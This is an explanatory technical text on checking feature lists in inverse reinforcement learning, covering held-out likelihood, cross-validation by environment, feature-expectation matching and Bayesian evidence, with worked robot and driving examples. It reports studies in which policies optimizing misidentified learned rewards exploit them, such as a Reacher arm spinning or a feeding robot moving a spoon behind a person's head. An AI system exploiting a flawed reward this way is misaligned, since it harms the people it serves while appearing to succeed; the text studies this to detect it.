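Held-out likelihood is best at detecting a missing feature when that feature changes what people do in the recorded situations. A practical way to look for one is to fit a much more flexible model, such as the per-segment reward, alongside the feature-based reward and measure how much better the flexible model predicts. The improvement gives an estimate of how much predictable behavior the feature list leaves unexplained, which is useful even though nobody would deploy the flexible model in a new city.

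Behavior cloning can serve the same purpose. In the street-crossing task, it scored 0.63 nats per decision higher than the best reward model, so the reward model missed a good deal of structure in the pedestrians' actions. The comparison between the two versions of AIRL suggests that some of this gap may be due to the planner.

Breaking the score down by situation helps locate the cause of poor predictions. If a taxi reward predicts well at noon but badly at 8 a.m., traffic is a likely cause. If the score drops on a few streets, the map may be wrong.

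All of this works only if the recordings include the missing property or something closely related to it. In the version of the station where the crowd's position is random, adding the crowd as a feature raises the score by about 0.19 nats per trip if the crowd's position was recorded. If it wasn't, even a flexible model can't achieve this gain.

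## Why can cross-validation miss a misidentified reward?

Reward misidentification means learning a reward that predicts test data well but leads to poor behavior, as measured by the true reward, when optimized. Cross-validation checks only the prediction, so a reward can pass even if a robot optimizing it would move through a crowd. A misidentified reward can pass in several unrelated ways.

### A corridor that stands in for a crowd

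The delivery robot's demonstrator has a reward of −1 for every 10 m of detour and −2 for passing the crowd. At site A, the short route runs through a narrow corridor where the crowd always stands. One engineer lists length and crowd as features. Another, whose robot has a good map but can't detect people, lists length and corridor. Crowd and corridor coincide on every route at site A, as the crowd and the food stall did earlier, so only the sum of their weights matters there. Any reward in which these two weights sum to −2, including both engineers' fitted rewards, scores −0.58 nats per choice on held-out trips.

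At site B, the crowd stands on an open short route, and the 10 m detour goes through an empty corridor.

| Reward learned at site A | Short route at B | Detour at B | Model takes the detour | Nats per choice at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd −2, corridor 0 (true) | −2 | −1 | 73% | −0.58 |
| Crowd −1, corridor −1 | −1 | −2 | 27% | −1.04 |
| Crowd 0, corridor −2 | 0 | −3 | 5% | −2.24 |

A coin flip scores −0.69, so both wrong rewards predict the person's choices at site B worse than chance. Under either one, a robot that always takes the route with the highest reward would walk through the crowd. A penalty on squared weights would choose the even split, but that is not a safe compromise.

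With nested cross-validation, the chosen feature depends on the order in which the features are listed. If corridor comes before crowd, the procedure attributes the whole effect to corridor, gains nothing by adding crowd, and stops with the wrong feature. It stops with the right one if crowd comes first.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a driving version of this problem, in which a learned reward gives credit for braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is on. A policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

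More data from site A can't distinguish the two rewards, because they are behaviorally equivalent there. At site A, the differences in length, crowd and corridor between the detour and the short route are (1, −1, −1) or (3, −1, −1). However one adds or scales these, the last two entries stay equal. Site B contributes (1, −1, 1), whose last two entries differ. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about such differences, taken over every pair of possible routes. If a second environment adds a difference that can't be made by adding and scaling those from the first, some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first environment can produce but not the feedback from the second. This is true even with unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

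Transfer between two environments can be safe in only one direction. Larian and colleagues give an example with two grid worlds made of the same white and gray cells in different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behavior in the first world also fits it in the second, but the reverse is not true. A reward learned in the first world can therefore be used safely in the second, while one learned in the second could fail in the first. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations from one environment determine the reward only along certain directions, no matter how many demonstrations there are. They add that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can determine the rest.

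### Optimization goes where the test data did not

The corridor reward works as long as the robot stays at site A. Other rewards fail even in the environment where they were learned, because optimizing them leads to states that the recordings hardly covered.

The most detailed experiments on this come from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-part arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they did the following:

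1. Train an expert policy on the true reward and record 324 trajectories, with anywhere from none to all of the actions replaced by random ones.
2. Pair every trajectory with every other and label the better one by the true reward, which gives 52,326 preferences.
3. Train a neural network reward r to predict the labels, with P(B is better than A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).
4. Test it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories.
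5. Train a new policy on the learned reward and compare it with a policy trained on the true reward.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on preferences | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
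| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that, on all three tasks, the first policy scores higher on the learned reward than the successful policy does. It would have scored badly if the training algorithm had failed to optimize that reward, so the problem is the reward itself.

The Reacher robot folds its arm and spins very fast. In the recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the network learned to reward angular velocity a little. This did no visible harm on the test pairs, where the network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach. But spinning produces velocities far beyond those in the recordings, and at those speeds the learned reward for velocity exceeds what the robot could earn by reaching the target.

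In nearly every recording of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The two rewards are almost the same until the spoon reaches the mouth, but then the robot keeps going and moves the spoon behind the person's head.

More preferences raised test accuracy but did not reliably fix the behavior. Going from 780 preferences to 52,326 raised test accuracy on Reacher from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success on Feeding rose far more, from 6% to 60%. In experiments with imperfect labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

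A larger reward class can make the mismatch worse. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller network using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the states used to compare them. On states from the preference data, the larger network was closer to the true reward (0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller one). On states that the policies reached during training, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). A test on held-out recordings can only detect the first difference.

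However, on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 preferences or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### What happened when the distractors were removed

Reacher's reward network had 13 inputs, and eight of them had no effect on the true reward: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the two coordinates of the target, and the two angular velocities. Tien and colleagues removed these eight features step by step. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and removing all of them improved it drastically.

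Validation and test accuracy also improved slightly, so the preferences contained some evidence against the distractors, and held-out data can be of some use in finding surplus features. A score that uses probabilities might have shown this evidence more clearly than the percentage of correct labels. But accuracy improved little compared with behavior, and across all their experiments Tien and colleagues found that validation error was not strongly correlated with performance.

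Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task. The misleading input was the signed distance between spoon and mouth, but the true reward uses the absolute distance. Listing the absolute distance instead would have prevented that mistake. Similarly, the itch-scratching reward improved greatly once it had an input for whether the robot had successfully scratched, even though this could already be computed from its existing inputs. So a feature list can fail because a feature is in the wrong form, as well as because features are missing or unnecessary.

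A missing feature caused an error that was easier to see in the recorded data. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 4% of the time, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99% of the time. The learned reward was already far from the true one on the recorded states, with an EPIC distance of 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a reward that could use the food information. An engineer can't calculate that distance without the true reward, but a held-out test might still detect an error on the recorded states.

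### From preferences to demonstrations

Tien and colleagues learned from preferences, whereas IRL learns from demonstrations, which changes the argument somewhat. Their formula in step 3 is the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories in the normalizing sum. Standard maximum-entropy IRL sums over every possible trajectory in the training environment, including those where the arm spins. If the reward gave too much credit for spinning, the arm would spin more in the model's trajectories than in the demonstrations, and the gradient would reduce the weight on spinning, a safeguard that preference learning lacks.

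The safeguard is lost when the normalizing sum covers only a set of generated candidates and none of them spins. It also doesn't apply outside the training environment, since the fit includes nothing about site B. Another weakness of demonstrations is that competent demonstrators rarely visit bad states, whereas Tien and colleagues' recordings included plenty of bad and random behavior.

There is evidence of the same problem when rewards are learned from demonstrations. *Masked IRL*, which uses the maximum-entropy objective with a sampled normalizing sum, starts from the observation that rewards learned from few demonstrations depend on irrelevant details of the state. A single path around a laptop might mean that the person wants to avoid the laptop, stay close to someone, or produce curved movements. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) finds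 that pooling demonstrations from several experts creates spurious correlations, which the learned reward picks up. Looking for a reward that holds across the experts improved generalization under certain kinds of change. Random cross-validation folds also pool the experts, so the held-out trips contain the same spurious correlations as the training trips.

### A wrong goal that is right on 99 days out of 100

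Even when the data do favor the true reward, the advantage may be too small to matter in an average score. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100 days correctly, but a few small errors about how the person pursues the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%.

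The example also works with likelihoods. Suppose the task is studying for an exam, and the wrong model assigns studying a probability of 99% every day. Over 100 days it scores −5.6 nats, mostly because of the last day, when the person doesn't study. A second model accounts for the exam but predicts the person's habits less precisely, assigning each day's actual behavior a probability of 94%. It scores lower, at −6.2 nats. An assistant built on the higher-scoring model would presumably keep suggesting things to study after the exam.

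Even when behavior is rich in detail, a model with the right goal may not win on likelihood. There is reason to expect it to, since the way people study, for example, depends on what they are studying for, so the right goal should help predict many small details. Steinhardt and Evans call this argument reasonable, but they point to language modeling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees, even though linguistic theory says that sentences have a tree structure. The street-crossing experiment by Kim and colleagues is a closer case than this analogy. In it, behavior cloning, which does not model goals, predicted pedestrians much better than any learned reward did.

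Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In the exam example, the wrong model scores −0.01 nats on a typical day and −4.6 nats on the last day, so reporting the last day's score separately makes the error obvious. This requires recordings that include the last day. Much of the available data on human behavior consists of short snapshots of many different people, which may never show the goal.

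### Features that make up for a wrong model of the person

When the assumed model of how people choose is wrong, a surplus feature can repair the predictions and damage the reward.

Suppose that half of the short detours and half of the long detours at the original station have a signpost. The person always notices a detour with a signpost but notices an unmarked one only half of the time. When the person doesn't notice the detour, they walk past the crowd. The person doesn't care about signposts. The engineer's model assumes that people know all the routes.

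| | True reward | Fit with length and crowd | Fit with signpost added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 10 m of detour | −1 | −0.78 | −0.86 |
| Passing the crowd | −2 | −0.98 | −0.43 |
| Passing a signpost | 0 | not listed | +1.28 |
| Held-out nats per choice | | −0.596 | −0.557 |

Adding the signpost feature brings the score within 0.003 nats of the best any model could achieve, and with enough trips, cross-validation will keep it. But the fitted reward now represents the person's ignorance as a fondness for signposts, and the crowd weight is even further from its true value. When an unmarked detour is 10 m longer, a robot that optimizes the reward fitted without the signpost feature correctly takes the detour, while one that optimizes the reward fitted with it walks through the crowd.

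Steinhardt and Evans describe similar mistakes. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a model that assumes people have full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days of waiting, a model that allows only for random errors becomes very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while a model that also allows for procrastination never reaches that confidence. An engineer could improve the first model's predictions by adding a feature for work done on the final day, but an assistant that optimized the resulting reward would help Alice put things off.

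*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* reports that in route choice, leaving out relevant states can make the learned reward absorb people's beliefs, their constraints, or how they came to be in the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that under a wrong model of behavior, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. More trips at the station would therefore make the signpost's estimated weight of 1.28 more precise, but that stability would not show that the weight is correct.

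### How sensitive is the reward to these errors?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Two theoretical papers give very different impressions of whether they do.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. The same holds for any error in the assumed transition rule. The only condition on the environment is that actions affect what happens next.

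Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. For someone with a discount factor of γ₂, the shaping term for a different factor γ₁ splits into two parts:

[γ₂Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next state).

The bracketed term is harmless shaping, but the remaining term is a real reward for reaching states with a high (or low) Φ. If the two discount factors are close, the remaining term is small relative to Φ. But Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper bound.

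Skalse and Abate also prove that under the standard models with some randomness, very different rewards can produce nearly identical policies, so a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the reward. However, if the engineer misjudges the parameter for how random people's choices are, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a bad case. When actions are continuous, they can construct a human whose behavior is extremely close to the assumed model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's choice probabilities at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their main result is more hopeful:

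expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence measures, in nats, how far the person's choices are from the assumed model's predictions under the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the weights change, and the theorem requires it to be above zero. When c is above zero, a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred reward.

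Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators with various biases. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray in a grid world, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected landing attempts from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot toward this imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily.

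These experiments avoided one difficulty of choosing features, because the unknown reward was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. There was no signpost feature that IRL could have used to explain the pilots' trouble with gravity. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between weights, since two rewards with nearly equal weights can rank policies in opposite orders. They find the condition on c opaque, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

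The two papers are compatible because they consider very different reward classes. Skalse and Abate's strongest results allow any reward, including every possible Φ. At site A, where the crowd and corridor features never differ, c is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. If the features differ on a few trips, c is positive but tiny, and the theorem permits a very large error. A short list of features that vary separately is much closer to what Hong and colleagues studied, and a neural network with 40 inputs is closer to what Skalse and Abate studied.

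Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward class might avoid some of their negative results, but they note that the restricted class must still contain the true reward. Another remedy is to check the model of human choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that many combinations of reward and planner explain the same behavior, and proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is known. At the station, paying people to reach a certain door as quickly as possible would soon show that they overlook unmarked detours.

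### Does it matter if the environment stays the same?

Equivalent rewards are harmless in an environment that never changes. A robot that will only ever work at site A can use the corridor feature without making anyone worse off, and the engineer doesn't have to pay for a people detector. For the same reason, engineers building a service such as route prediction in a city with plenty of recent data needn't worry too much about which of two equivalent rewards is the true one.

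But the reply covers only rewards that are equivalent on every trajectory the robot might take, and the spinning arm shows how much that excludes. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid-world tasks to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived. A reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere. The training and test environments are identical.

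In one of these tasks, which also contains lava, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how often a run learned the spurious goal. Their own method, which chooses the most informative trajectories for a person to rank, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Five runs per method is modest evidence, but the wide spread under ordinary preference learning suggests that two engineers with the same data and features could end up with robots that behave very differently.

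### Splitting by environment

Cross-validation can detect a misidentified reward more easily when it holds out whole environments. Suppose an engineer has 500 trips, five of them from site B. If random folds mix the two sites, a feature list with length and corridor scores at most 0.017 nats per choice below one that also includes the crowd. The standard error is about 0.02, so the one-standard-error rule would keep the shorter list and its wrong feature. If the engineer instead trains on site A and tests only on site B, the gap between the corridor reward and the crowd reward is 1.66 nats per choice. A gap that large will often be visible even with only five trips.

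Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a robotic version of this test. A simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. The learned reward ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly when the colors stayed the same, and 54% when they were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, and on a similar task of pulling the larger cube it fell from 100% to 5%. Random guessing would rank about half of the pairs correctly, so the rewards that scored 17% and 5% clearly depended on color.

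More varied training data helped only partly. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward on several tasks, with the larger cube red in some and blue in others. Accuracy on swapped colors in the picking task (without images) rose from 54% to 60% with two tasks and 71% with four. Adding the reason for each preference, "the cube is larger", to the two-task training raised accuracy to 82% with the better of their two methods.

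This works only if the correlation breaks in some environment. If the crowd at site B also stood in a corridor, holding out site B would be no more informative than holding out trips at site A, and adding a hundred such sites wouldn't help. Hwang and colleagues could swap the colors because they already knew that color was the likely source of the error. An engineer with a fixed set of recordings can at least check, for each pair of features on the list, whether the correlation between them breaks at any held-out site.

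## What does matching feature expectations on new tasks add?

On its training tasks, a maximum-entropy fit matches the demonstrators' average for every feature in the reward. This holds for any feature list, good or bad, so the length-only reward at the station exactly reproduces the person's average detour of 7.7 m. New trips on the same tasks hardly help to test the list, because their averages differ from the old ones only by chance. An engineer has to test it on features outside the reward or tasks outside the training data.

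### Features outside the reward

The length-only reward predicts that the person passes the crowd on 59% of trips, but the person passes it on only 50%. With 100 trips, the standard error of this gap is about 2 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap, 0.50 − 0.59 = −0.09, is also the gradient of the fit with respect to the crowd feature's weight. If the engineer added the feature with a weight of zero and resumed fitting, the weight would start to fall. A gap in a left-out feature therefore means that adding the feature would improve the fit, and the sign of the gap shows whether its weight would rise or fall from zero. The engineer can check hundreds of candidate features this way with one fitted model.

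The check is even more useful when the crowd's position is random. The length-only model then predicts that half of the trips pass the crowd, but the person passes it on only 26%. If someone recorded where the crowd stood, a few dozen trips are enough to reveal this gap, far fewer than the detour choices alone would need. But a food stall that always stands next to the crowd would show the same gap, so the engineer might add the stall as a feature instead of the crowd.

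Even a listed feature can reveal a problem if the engineer splits the training trips into groups, because the fit only matches the overall average. These are the average detours at the original station:

| Trips | Person | Length-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Detour is 10 m longer | 7.3 m | 4.5 m |
| Detour is 30 m longer | 8.1 m | 10.8 m |
| All | 7.7 m | 7.7 m |

### All features on a new task

At site B, where the crowd and the corridor are on different routes, the rewards learned at site A make very different predictions:

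| | Person | Crowd −1, corridor −1 | Corridor −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the crowd | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Uses the corridor | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Average detour | 7.3 m | 2.7 m | 0.5 m |

The engineer with the corridor feature can't use the first row because the robot can't detect people. The other two rows are enough to show that something is wrong, but not that the crowd is the cause.

A gap this large takes very few trips to detect. The person has about an 87% chance of passing the crowd at most twice in five trips, compared with about 0.1% under the corridor reward.

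Held-out likelihood also exposes the corridor reward at site B. Comparing feature averages shows, in addition, that the model avoids corridors far too much. It also doesn't require the normalizing sum Z, only a policy that the engineer can run many times. Neither check exposes the corridor reward at a new site where the crowd also stands in a corridor.

All these predictions come from the maximum-entropy policy, which varies its choices as people do. A robot that always took the best route under the true reward would never pass the crowd at site B, while the person passes it on 27% of trips. The robot would still get a higher reward, −1 per trip compared with the person's −1.27. A mismatch between the deployed robot and the person may therefore be an improvement, so it's better to test the reward with the maximum-entropy policy.

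### What a match guarantees

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for policies that match the expert's feature expectations takes only a few steps to derive. Write μ(π) for the feature expectation of policy π, μ(E) for the expert's, and w\* for the true weights. Since the reward is linear, the expected total reward of π is w\* · μ(π), and the difference from the expert is

|w\* · μ(π) − w\* · μ(E)| = |w\* · (μ(π) − μ(E))| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖.

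The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng scale the true weights so that their absolute values sum to at most one, which also keeps ‖w\*‖ at or below one. So if the two feature expectations are within ε of each other, the loss is at most ε.

At site B, with length measured in tens of metres, the corridor policy's expectations for length and crowd are 0.97 away from the person's. The true weight vector, (−1, −2), has a norm of 2.24, so the loss is at most 0.97 × 2.24, or about 2.2 per trip. The actual loss is 0.68. The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst possible weights with that norm.

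The proof does not use the learned weights, so matching feature expectations at site A is good evidence that the policy works there, but it is no evidence that the same reward will work at site B.

The guarantee also needs the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features being compared. Suppose it has an extra part e(s) that they can't express, never larger than E in either direction. Over a whole trajectory with discount factor γ, this part can add up to E/(1 − γ), positive for one policy and negative for the other. The bound becomes

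loss ≤ ε + 2E/(1 − γ).

Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate when E is small. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, an inexpressible part of 0.01 can reduce the total reward by 2, out of a maximum of 100. But the crowd is a large omission. At the original station, a policy with exactly the person's average detour can pass the crowd on up to 74% of trips, which lowers the true reward by 0.49 per trip even though ε is zero.

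For an imperfect match, Haug and colleagues add a term to their teaching-risk bound. This added term shrinks as the match on the visible features improves, but even a perfect match does not reduce the teaching-risk term.

Later theory extends the guarantee to larger reward classes but still assumes that the true reward is in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss for every reward in a chosen class, with a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n for n demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for a learner that can't copy the expert exactly, but makes the same assumption about the reward.

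An engineer can compare the policy with the demonstrator on features that are not in the reward. For example, the engineer can train a policy on a reward with five features and compare it with the demonstrator on fifty. If all fifty match closely, the guarantee covers any true reward that is a weighted sum of those fifty.

### A test on a California highway

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhiyu Huang, Jingda Wu and Chen Lv fitted rewards to drivers on US Highway 101, using the NGSIM recordings. Their eight features were:

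- speed
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk
- risk in front and risk behind, each of which grows as the time gap to the nearest car shrinks
- collision
- interaction, the total braking that the car causes in others

They fixed the collision weight at −10 and learned the other weights. They took 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes, and split each driver's track into 50 five-second pieces. For each driver, they trained on 35 randomly chosen pieces and tested on the other 15. A program generated about 30 candidate trajectories for each piece, with different final speeds and lanes.

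They used three measures. Feature difference is the distance between the driver's average features and the model's. Log-likelihood is the log-probability of the driver's trajectory among the candidates. "Human likeness" is the distance between the driver's final position and the closest of the three most probable candidates, so lower is better.

| Reward | Log-likelihood, training | Human likeness, training | Human likeness, test |
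|---|---|---|---|
| One per driver | −2.062 | 1.57 m | 2.07 m |
| Same, without interaction feature | −2.145 | 1.71 m | 2.20 m |
| Same, other cars don't react | −2.016 | 1.53 m | 2.15 m |
| Shared by all drivers | −2.411 | 2.23 m | 2.68 m |
| Same, without interaction feature | −2.474 | 2.47 m | 3.41 m |
| Same, other cars don't react | −2.381 | 2.16 m | 3.17 m |

Dropping the interaction feature raised the test error by 6% for the personal rewards and 27% for the shared one, which is decent evidence that it belongs in the feature set. Simulating other cars as if they never reacted improved both training measures but made the test error worse, so someone relying on the training measures would have chosen the wrong simulator.

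The table omits feature difference because Huang, Wu and Lv show it only as a training curve for one driver. The fit ensures that it falls to a small number, though their penalty on squared weights leaves a slight gap in each feature, proportional to its weight. They already had the candidates and features for the test pieces, so computing the difference there would have taken almost no extra work. It could have revealed errors that the distance between final positions doesn't measure, such as a car reaching the right place by braking much harder than the driver did.

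The test pieces also overlap heavily with the training pieces. A track lasts only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second pieces must start about a second apart, and most test pieces share about four of their five seconds with a training piece. This probably inflates the measured performance of the personal rewards most. Two conventional driving models had errors of 4.50 m and 4.99 m, but each made only one guess, while the models using learned rewards made three.

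*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a cleaner test, with 2,246 urban driving situations kept out of training. It again scored final positions and choices of trajectory, not feature differences.

### Unseen scenes in 2026

Kim and colleagues come closer to the test described here. They ran each fitted model on held-out street maps and traffic scenarios and compared its averages with each participant's. Their reward is a neural network without hand-picked features, so they compared how often each action occurs and how often an episode ends well, which on the highway means overtaking every car. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The last row is for a simple rule based on the time until a collision.

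| Model | Crossing: actions | Crossing: success | Highway: actions | Highway: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 6.6 | 28.0 | 3.1 | 12.3 |
| Limited foresight | 3.3 | 17.8 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Behavior cloning | 2.4 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 2.8 | 51.4 | 2.1 | 14.6 |

On the crossing task, the simple rule matches people's actions better than either learned reward does, but its success rate differs from theirs by 51 points. Comparing only the actions would have missed this gap. Held-out likelihood also gives a different ranking from the table. On the highway, behavior cloning had a far better likelihood than standard AIRL, but its success rate was further from the participants'.

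Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, found a similar disagreement. They recorded ten pairs of people talking as they drove motorized wheelchairs around an office building, and fitted a reward with terms such as separation, speed and acceleration. When they held out one pair at a time, the average log-likelihood was −3.360, almost as good as when they fitted all pairs (−3.346) and much better than chance (−4.774). By that measure, the reward generalizes very well to new people.

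Two simulated wheelchairs then drove the same routes. In an aisle with cones, they spent 60.5% of the time side by side in one direction and 68.9% in the other, compared with 34.0% and 36.0% for the drivers. In a clear aisle, their average sideways separation in one direction was 1.17 m, close to the drivers' 1.09 m, but its standard deviation was 0.14 m, against 0.45 m. The drivers switched every few seconds between a close diagonal formation and a wider one, while the wheelchairs settled in between because the reward is highest at a single separation. Comparing average separations would have missed this. Adding squared separation to the compared features would reveal the difference in spread, but not the two formations.

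Not all of these gaps come from the reward. Morales and Ferreri also added strict safety rules and changed several of the fitted weights by hand. They made these changes because a fit that ranks options at single moments can't detect problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The same limitation is a reason to use this kind of test.

### Scaling, sampling error and new demonstrations

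A total feature difference depends on units, so the features need a common scale. Huang, Wu and Lv divide each feature by its maximum in the data, so one extreme braking event can shrink every other braking difference. Fixed constants, such as the 5 m/s² that the 2022 paper uses for acceleration, keep the scale the same across data sets.

Features on the same scale can still differ in importance. In one of Abbeel and Ng's simulated driving styles, the aim is to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learned policy only 32%, while their collision rates were 11.7% and 13.3%. The lane gap is much larger, but it hardly affects the learned reward because the learned weights for the middle and right lanes are nearly equal. It helps to look at each gap separately, first comparing it with its standard error to judge whether it is real, and then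 estimating how much it would lower the reward.

Morales and Ferreri also measure how much one pair of drivers differs from all the other pairs. For sideways separation in the clear aisle, this difference was typically 0.08 m to 0.09 m, while the simulated wheelchairs differed from the drivers by 0.27 m to 0.28 m. Only speed was within the human range in every condition. That is weak evidence about preferences, because a speed limiter capped the drivers at 1.24 m/s and the planner had the same maximum.

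Sampling error can be large when demonstrations are few. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for their algorithm to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. For eight features, a loss of at most 10% of the maximum total reward and 95% confidence, that is about 9,200 demonstrations. For 20 features it is about 26,700. These are worst-case numbers, and in their grid-world experiments a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert. The algorithm needed fewer still when they told it which features mattered.

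A quick check uses the standard error of a feature's average, which is the feature's standard deviation across trips divided by the square root of the number of trips. An engineer who compares 20 features should expect about one to be off by more than two standard errors by chance. Checking rare events takes far more data. If the demonstrators never crash in 50 trips, a model that crashes once in 100 trips will still appear to match them.

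The biggest practical obstacle is that someone has to demonstrate the new task. Morales and Ferreri also tested their wheelchairs in four computer-generated arrangements of cones. Nobody had driven through these arrangements, so Morales and Ferreri used the results to judge safety and progress and made no claim about whether the wheelchairs drove like people. Even a handful of new demonstrations can expose an error as large as the one at site B, but only if the engineer runs the comparison before adding them to the training data, because the fit will match their averages too once they are included.

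## Can Bayesian evidence decide how many features to keep?

Bayesian evidence can decide this to some extent. It scores a reward class on the same demonstrations that determine its weights, so the engineer doesn't have to hold any out or collect new ones. It is good for judging whether a feature improves predictions enough to justify another weight. It can't distinguish between two features that always occur together, and a popular shortcut for calculating the evidence gives wrong results in that case.

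### Averaging over the weights

A maximum-likelihood fit finds the best weights in a class. The evidence measures how well the class predicts the data on average, over all the weights that seemed plausible beforehand. The engineer describes those weights with a prior p(w | C) for each class C. The evidence is

P(D | C) = ∫ P(D | w, C) p(w | C) dw,

where D stands for the demonstrations. The ratio of the evidence for two classes is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the odds the engineer would have given beforehand yields the odds after seeing the data. A difference of 2.3 nats in log evidence is a Bayes factor of 10.

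Adding a feature never lowers the best likelihood, but it can lower the average likelihood over the prior. The probabilities that a model class gives to all possible data sets add up to one, so a class that could explain many kinds of behavior has less probability left for each. If the new weight fits the data only within a narrow range, most of the prior lies outside that range and lowers the average. A surplus feature lowers the average in this way while barely raising the best likelihood.

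The log evidence also equals the sum of the log-probabilities of each demonstration given the ones before it. It is therefore similar to held-out likelihood, except that the training set starts empty. Classes with many weights not yet determined by the data tend to predict the first few demonstrations poorly.

### The Laplace approximation and BIC

The integral rarely has an exact solution. The Laplace approximation replaces the peak of likelihood times prior with a bell curve:

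log P(D | C) ≈ log P(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (K/2) log 2π − ½ log |A|.

Here ŵ is the most probable weight vector, K is the number of weights, A is the matrix of second derivatives of −log(likelihood × prior) at ŵ, and |A| is its determinant. A sharper peak has a larger |A|, which makes the deduction larger. For a linear maximum-entropy reward, the likelihood's contribution to A is the feature covariance under the model, summed over the demonstrations, so it takes little extra computation once the weights are fitted.

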